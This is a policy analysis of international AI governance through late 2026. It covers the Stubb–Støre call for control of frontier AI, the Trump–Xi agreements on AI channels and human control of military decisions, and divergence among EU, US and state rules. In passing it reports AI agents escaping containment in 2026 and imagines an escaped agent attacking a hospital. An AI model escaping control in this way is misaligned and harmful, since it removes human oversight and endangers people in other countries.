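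These proposals address a real gap, because most developing countries have had little say in the rules that wealthy countries wrote. They also suit China, which faces American restrictions on advanced chips and would benefit from a norm against technological barriers. In September 2026, China's foreign ministry repeated its support for a UN-led system but also called talks with Washington an "important pathway", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

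In its AI Action Plan, quoted by Transformer, the Trump administration objects that too many international efforts of this kind have promoted "burdensome regulations" or vague codes of conduct, or have come under the influence of Chinese companies.

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to have enforceable "red lines" for AI in operation by the end of 2026, but did not say what the red lines should be. With less than a month left, governments have not agreed on any.

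### The calls of September 2026

The escapes by AI agents in the summer of 2026 gave governments a more concrete reason to act. On 21 September, Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" in New York. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) sets out its main demands:

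- Companies should test models before deployment, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- Countries in every region should have access to trusted experts who can evaluate models.
- UN members should explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI passes certain levels of capability.

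Twenty-two leaders endorsed the call, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya, as well as European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not. Sada El-Balad notes that the published document does not explain why the United States and China are absent.

The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) describes this as a call for binding measures, but the call is not itself binding. It does not specify the capability levels or how compliance would be verified. Stubb prefers a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, according to the Romanian news site DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. He was willing to consider a body outside the UN so that countries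 would not reject the idea just because the UN would run it.

The next day Trump told the General Assembly that international supervision of AI was a "globalist scheme", according to Anews' *British premier calls for single set of global AI standards* (2026). Hours later British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed to the Assembly "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. He wanted Britain to act as an "honest broker" and promised to make AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027, when leaders of the world's largest economies will meet in Manchester, according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026).

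Burnham has not published a draft of the standards. In September he said they should provide the "transparency and access" that governments need to prepare for AI's risks. By the end of November he had added prompt reporting of incidents and independent checks on developers. These aims closely resemble those of the Finnish and Norwegian call, which Britain did not endorse. Støre still hopes the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency will take up the subject, because he finds both more focused than the UN.

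The British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants to go beyond principles. Alongside its November report, it asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety and security during its G20 presidency in 2027. Unlike a G20 declaration, a convention could bind the states that joined, but it would also take much longer if the Council of Europe's treaty is a guide. That treaty was still waiting for ratifications more than a year after governments signed it.

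The G20 is a sensible place to look for an agreement on frontier AI because it includes the United States, China and the EU. It normally works by consensus, so each of them can usually block an agreement. G20 leaders adopted a declaration in South Africa in 2025 even though the United States boycotted the summit. But an agreement on frontier models would achieve little without the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. Burnham's plan could also cause continuing friction with Washington, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Burnham does have some support from the industry. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called Britain the best country to lead on global regulation, NDTV Profit reports.

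### What Trump and Xi said, and what they wrote down

The United States and China have made more progress together than Trump's speech at the UN suggested. Their first notable agreement on AI came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The White House put this in a written statement, the Slovak newspaper Pravda reported in *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia*.

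Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September 2026. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), they established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel to communicate about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the Chinese government's written account also included both. Such a channel could help if, for instance, an escaped American AI agent attacked a Chinese hospital and Beijing had to judge quickly whether the attack was deliberate.

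Neither leader agreed to slow down. Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and did not want to open up its technology to a country it was beating. Before the meeting, he had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that the Department of Justice was America's guardrail, according to Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development’*.

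Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more ambitious dialogue, suggesting it could cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. In November he also expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). China is not a member of the international network of testing institutes, so this would open a new route for such exchanges.

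The two presidents met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

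The Chinese account is much less specific. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. This was a proposal by Xi, and it does not mention the military. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) presents Xinhua's wording alongside Bessent's.

The missing text matters because Bessent's two phrases could mean different things. A drone could not choose a target alone if people must take part in *any* military decision, but perhaps it could if only *major* actions need a person, depending on what counts as major. "Involved" is also vague. It could describe an officer who studies the evidence or one who approves a machine's recommendation in seconds. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government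 has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. The 2024 statement promised human control only over the use of nuclear weapons and otherwise called for care in developing military AI, but it had a text that governments could quote to each other later.

In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in Spain on military AI endorsed a set of principles. The United States and China did not, which is further evidence that both are wary of written limits.

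Trump's remarks around the Shenzhen meeting appear to conflict. At the summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, which Euronews contrasted with Xi's message in its headline, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump afterwards announced "joint guardrails" with China and told Fox News that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". The remarks are consistent if he accepts a limited deal between the two leading AI powers but rejects rules that other countries help to write. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the guardrails in writing.

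## Why is international agreement still incomplete?

The two strongest explanations for why governments have agreed on so little are that the United States controls access to most of the leading models and that its policy can change sharply under a new president. Different values explain more of the disagreement about uses such as hiring than about frontier models, where several governments list much the same dangers. Some rules for frontier developers are also becoming more similar, though often only in outline.

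### Different harms and different legal traditions

Governments that worry about different harms write different rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares nine frameworks for frontier AI: six American state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. All the state bills cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. The EU chapter also covers dangers to society, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

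This helps explain why the EU regulates hiring tools so closely while Washington concentrates on hacking. It explains less about frontier models, because even China's list of dangers overlaps with American ones. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) finds that the dangerous capabilities in California's law directly parallel those in China's AI Safety Governance Framework. California's law is binding, but China's framework is still advisory.

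Legal traditions explain some of the difference in form. EU product law often requires a manufacturer to show that a product is safe before selling it, and the AI Act applies this method to high-risk systems. Bowen and Lölfing describe the EU's risk levels as conditions for entering the market and the American ones as triggers for enforcement afterwards. Unlike other international bodies, the EU can also pass regulations that, as *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) points out, automatically bind companies as well as governments. After a G20 or UN agreement, each country would still have to pass its own law.

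American and European legal traditions are closer than they look. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, a draft bill in Congress belongs to an American tradition of consumer product safety law and, like the EU's AI Act, would require safety checks before release. Tradition also cannot explain sudden changes in policy. Biden required developers to report on their largest models in 2023, and Trump ended the requirement in 2025, although American legal culture had stayed much the same.

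### Control of the models and rivalry with China

Most of the leading developers are American, so the US government can influence who else sees their models. Britain's AISI discovered this in September 2026, and the EU had already waited months for access to Anthropic's Mythos. In late May, Anthropic proposed giving access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*, the company had told the Commission it needed the US government's permission.

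The two sides then spent months negotiating the terms, and American limits on foreign access complicated the talks. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September but would not get the newer Mythos 5.1. OpenAI had given the EU access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model in May, so the US government was not the only obstacle.

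This imbalance gives the US little reason to accept shared rules on access, which other governments have reason to want. Domestic regulation does not follow the same pattern. The EU and the UK both depend on American models, yet the EU has a detailed law while the UK has none for frontier developers. California regulates the largest developers even though several of them are based there.

American officials most often cite rivalry with China as their reason for avoiding strict rules. The University of Turku notes that the White House's legislative framework of March 2026 presents light regulation as a way of "ensuring American AI dominance". Rivalry also helps explain both the opposition to long reviews and the export controls on Anthropic's models. The European Commission warned that those controls should not be discriminatory, according to Euronews.

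Rivalry with China seems to make the US government resist measures that would delay only American companies, though it can still support measures that protect American security or that both countries adopt. Rivalry alone does not explain why the same administration has backed voluntary testing and outside audits, or why it began an AI dialogue with China. Rivalry also does not always weaken rules, since China is trying to catch up with the United States but still makes companies file public chatbots with a regulator.

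### Trade pressure and changes of government

The Trump administration has objected strongly to the EU enforcing its digital laws against American companies. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, argues that this pressure, along with complaints from European companies and politicians, led the Commission to consider pausing the AI Act. The EU later postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), from the Spanish research institute Funcas, says policymakers probably feared that strict rules, combined with reliance on American infrastructure, would put European companies at a disadvantage.

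American pressure is a poor explanation for which rules the EU delayed. The EU postponed rules that affect many European companies, but kept to its timetable for supervising general-purpose models, most of whose leading developers are American. Trade pressure could have more influence on how firmly the Commission uses its new powers, so the Commission's decisions on OpenAI and Anthropic will be a better test of American influence than the delay.

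Changes of government explain the sharpest reversals in American policy. The Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in September 2024, and five months later the Trump administration declined to sign the Paris statement. But a new government does not always bring a new policy. Labour replaced the Conservatives in Britain in 2024, and the country still has no frontier AI law.

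American policy also shifted in 2026 without a change of president, after Mythos demonstrated its hacking ability. CSIS concludes that the administration still opposes regulation, but that its opposition reaches its limits when a model gains an ability that voluntary arrangements were not designed for.

### No agreed way to measure risk

Governments have not agreed on how to measure risk, which makes it harder to set a common limit. Counting the computing power used in training is simple but misses much of what makes a model capable. The American benchmark for cyber capabilities is classified, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that smaller developers are unhappy with the secrecy.

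The White House Accord names no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It leaves the signatory companies to develop standards at regular meetings.

The underlying science may also be immature. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) suggests that gaps shared by many companies' safety frameworks may reflect underdeveloped technical methods. *Position* (2026) argues that tests of a model's behaviour cannot verify the safety claims governments now demand.

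These difficulties help explain why governments have not produced the common risk thresholds that ministers discussed in Seoul. Governments can still set rules, however. The EU and California adopted compute thresholds despite their flaws, and China set a minimum pass rate for chatbots' answers.

Some disagreements would remain even with better measurements. An employer can calculate in minutes how much more often its software shortlists men than women, but governments disagree about whether to require this calculation and how large a gap is acceptable.

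### The case that rules are converging

CSIS sees an "emerging consensus" behind these disagreements. In the frameworks it compared, developers are expected to assess dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, write a safety framework and publish at least part of it. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates frontier models, compares the state laws and the EU's Code of Practice in more detail. The White House Accord came after both analyses, but it can be set beside the same texts:

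| | EU Code | California | Illinois | Seoul commitments | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Sent to the AI Office; a summary published if needed to assess or reduce risk | Published, and binding on the company | Published, and binding from 2028 | Published | Internal controls instead of a published framework |
| Incident reporting | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No deadline | Not among its four layers |
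| Outside checks | Independent evaluators for new frontier models, with exceptions | Optional, but the company must disclose their role | Yearly audit from 2028 | Optional | Auditor or evaluator checks the company's controls |
| Legal force | Voluntary, but helps show compliance with the AI Act | Binding | Binding | None | None |

The texts agree most on safety frameworks and least on reporting incidents. Even when two of them cover the same subject, the details can lead to different results. Suppose a thief copies a model's weights. A company that follows the EU's Code must report this serious security breach within five days, but it might not have to report the theft to California if nobody was hurt.

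Outside checks differ just as much. The auditor in Illinois will check whether a developer followed the required procedures, but not whether its models are safe. The Accord's auditor assesses whether a company's controls work. Evaluators under the EU's Code examine the model itself, and the Code recommends giving them at least 20 working days before release. They may also need records of the model's reasoning and a version with few safeguards. A developer could therefore pass an audit in Illinois even if its European evaluators had concerns about the model.

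Part of the convergence comes from governments adopting what large companies already did. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, looked for precedents for the Code's safety measures and, for most measures, found relevant passages in documents from at least five companies.

CSIS likewise finds that American states passed modest bills that reflected industry practice, while stricter ones failed. For example, California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York includes this requirement.

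An existing practice is harder for a company to drop once it becomes law, but such a law is weak evidence that governments agree on how much risk to accept. The CSIS comparison also leaves out British policy because the UK has no frontier AI law.

According to MultiState, OpenAI has endorsed the American state laws as the basis for a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Large developers have an interest in following one set of rules, and that interest may bring the laws closer together even if governments do not negotiate.

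### Does the Brussels effect hold for AI?

The *Brussels effect* is the tendency of EU rules to spread beyond Europe. The legal scholar Anu Bradford theorizes that companies may apply EU standards everywhere because making one product is cheaper than making two, and that other governments may copy EU laws. Companies are most likely to apply the standards everywhere when they cannot afford to leave the European market and cannot easily make a separate European version.

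The standard example is the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Crum notes that Apple and Google adopted its standards worldwide and that it inspired privacy laws in California and Brazil.

The most detailed figures on companies and the AI Act come from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which studied the public disclosures of 2,973 companies. Only 13% had a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those frameworks mentioned the Act. Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports that 47% of the companies citing the Act have their headquarters outside the EU. That is roughly 96 companies, or about 3% of the full sample.

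Some of those companies may also cite the Act because they sell AI systems in the EU and must comply with it there. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* distinguishes this direct legal reach from other countries copying the law. A mention in a disclosure does not show that a company gives its American customers protections that only EU law requires, which would be stronger evidence of the Brussels effect.

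Privacy research gives a better idea of what companies actually do. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) measured how 525 popular websites behaved for visitors from different countries. The sites made about half as many connections to tracking companies for visitors in Germany or Spain as for visitors outside the EU. Only 28% showed cookie banners in every country. EU privacy law changed the sites' behaviour, but many limited the change to Europe. The paper's term for this is a "Brussels shield".

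Crum expects AI companies to adapt their applications to each market, which is easier than dividing a social network's users. The argument is strongest for products such as hiring software and weaker for the underlying models, because a developer would rarely want to train a separate frontier model for Europe. If a developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities to satisfy the EU, the results are useful everywhere, but the developer can still change filters, features and release dates by country.

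Safety documents prepared for the EU could also spread to other countries. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes a choice between writing them for Europe alone and writing them so that other regulators could accept them too. A regulator in Canada or Japan might find it easier to ask for an existing report than to design its own.

Few governments have copied the EU's AI Act. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, published by the transatlantic policy institute CEPA, found that Peru's laws were similar and Norway was preparing to adopt the Act, but most other countries were choosing lighter rules. It also identified two larger economies, Canada and Brazil, as drafting similar laws. Canada has let its bill lapse, and Brazil has not finished its own. *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence?* (2025) also finds the effect less apparent for AI than it was for online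 shopping and social media.

### Products that companies keep out of Europe

A company can also respond to strict rules by withholding a product. In June 2026 Apple announced that its new Siri AI assistant would be available on Macs in the EU but not on iPhones or iPads. ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* reports that the September launch included the UK but not the EU or China.

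The dispute concerns the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, not the AI Act. The law requires Apple to let rival assistants work with its devices. Apple argued that giving them deep access would be dangerous because attackers can hijack an AI system to steal passwords or change files. It offered to build an intermediary to limit the risk and to introduce it over 18 months, according to MacRumors' *New Siri AI Features Won't Be Available in EU Later This Year* (2026).

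The Commission saw this as a request to be exempt from the law for at least 18 months. PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault* reports that the Commission's spokesman insisted the decision to withhold Siri AI was "Apple's and Apple's only". Both accounts can be partly true, since the law allowed the product, but on a condition that Apple refused to meet. The case shows that a large company will sometimes divide its market instead of applying European rules everywhere.

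The evidence that the AI Act itself keeps products out of the EU is weaker. FII Institute's *Politics Local AI Everywhere* (2026), an opinion piece, cites a survey of more than 1,000 technology companies. Nearly 60% of developers in the EU and UK reported delayed launches, and a third had removed features to comply with rules. But the UK has no AI act, so a figure that combines the two cannot isolate the effect of the EU's Act. According to the piece, the largest open-source provider also held back releases in the EU in 2024 and 2025 for fear of regulatory risk. The Commission could not yet enforce the Act's rules for models in those years, so uncertainty about future enforcement may have mattered as much as the rules.

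### Learning from different rules, or exploiting them

Different rules can be useful while nobody knows which ones work. Crum favours a theory called *experimentalist governance*, in which governments pursue similar goals in their own ways, watch one another's results and copy what succeeds. CSIS similarly regards American states' laws as trials that Congress can learn from, rather than obstacles to a national standard.

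From 2028, Illinois's audits could help show how its law affects AI developers. But the same few developers also fall under the laws of California and New York, so researchers may struggle to tell which law changed their behaviour. Governments also need to see one another's results, but the White House has not published its testing framework, and developers send their full safety reports under the EU's Code to the AI Office rather than publishing them.

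These differences cost companies money. Bowen and Lölfing point out that the EU's technical standards only partly match the NIST framework and other standards used in the United States. A company that sells the same high-risk system in both places may have to keep two sets of documents and tests. Google can absorb that cost more easily than a small supplier of hiring software can.

The more serious objection is that risky work will move to wherever the rules are weakest. CEPA warns that money and talent may leave Europe for more permissive markets, but gives no figures. Leading developers have stayed in California despite its law, which is some evidence against a simple race to the bottom. However, the law has been in force for less than a year and its penalties are small, so it is not a strong test.

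A company can also take advantage of weak rules without moving its headquarters. It can release a product first in a lenient country, or run a dangerous test somewhere that does not require it to report an escape.

Differences between governments' rules matter more when one country's mistakes can harm people in another. If Colorado regulates hiring software badly, most of the people affected will be job applicants in Colorado, and other governments can learn from the mistake with little harm to their own citizens. But a badly contained AI agent can attack a hospital in a country that had no say in how its developer tested it. The argument for letting governments experiment is therefore much stronger for hiring tools than for containing frontier models.
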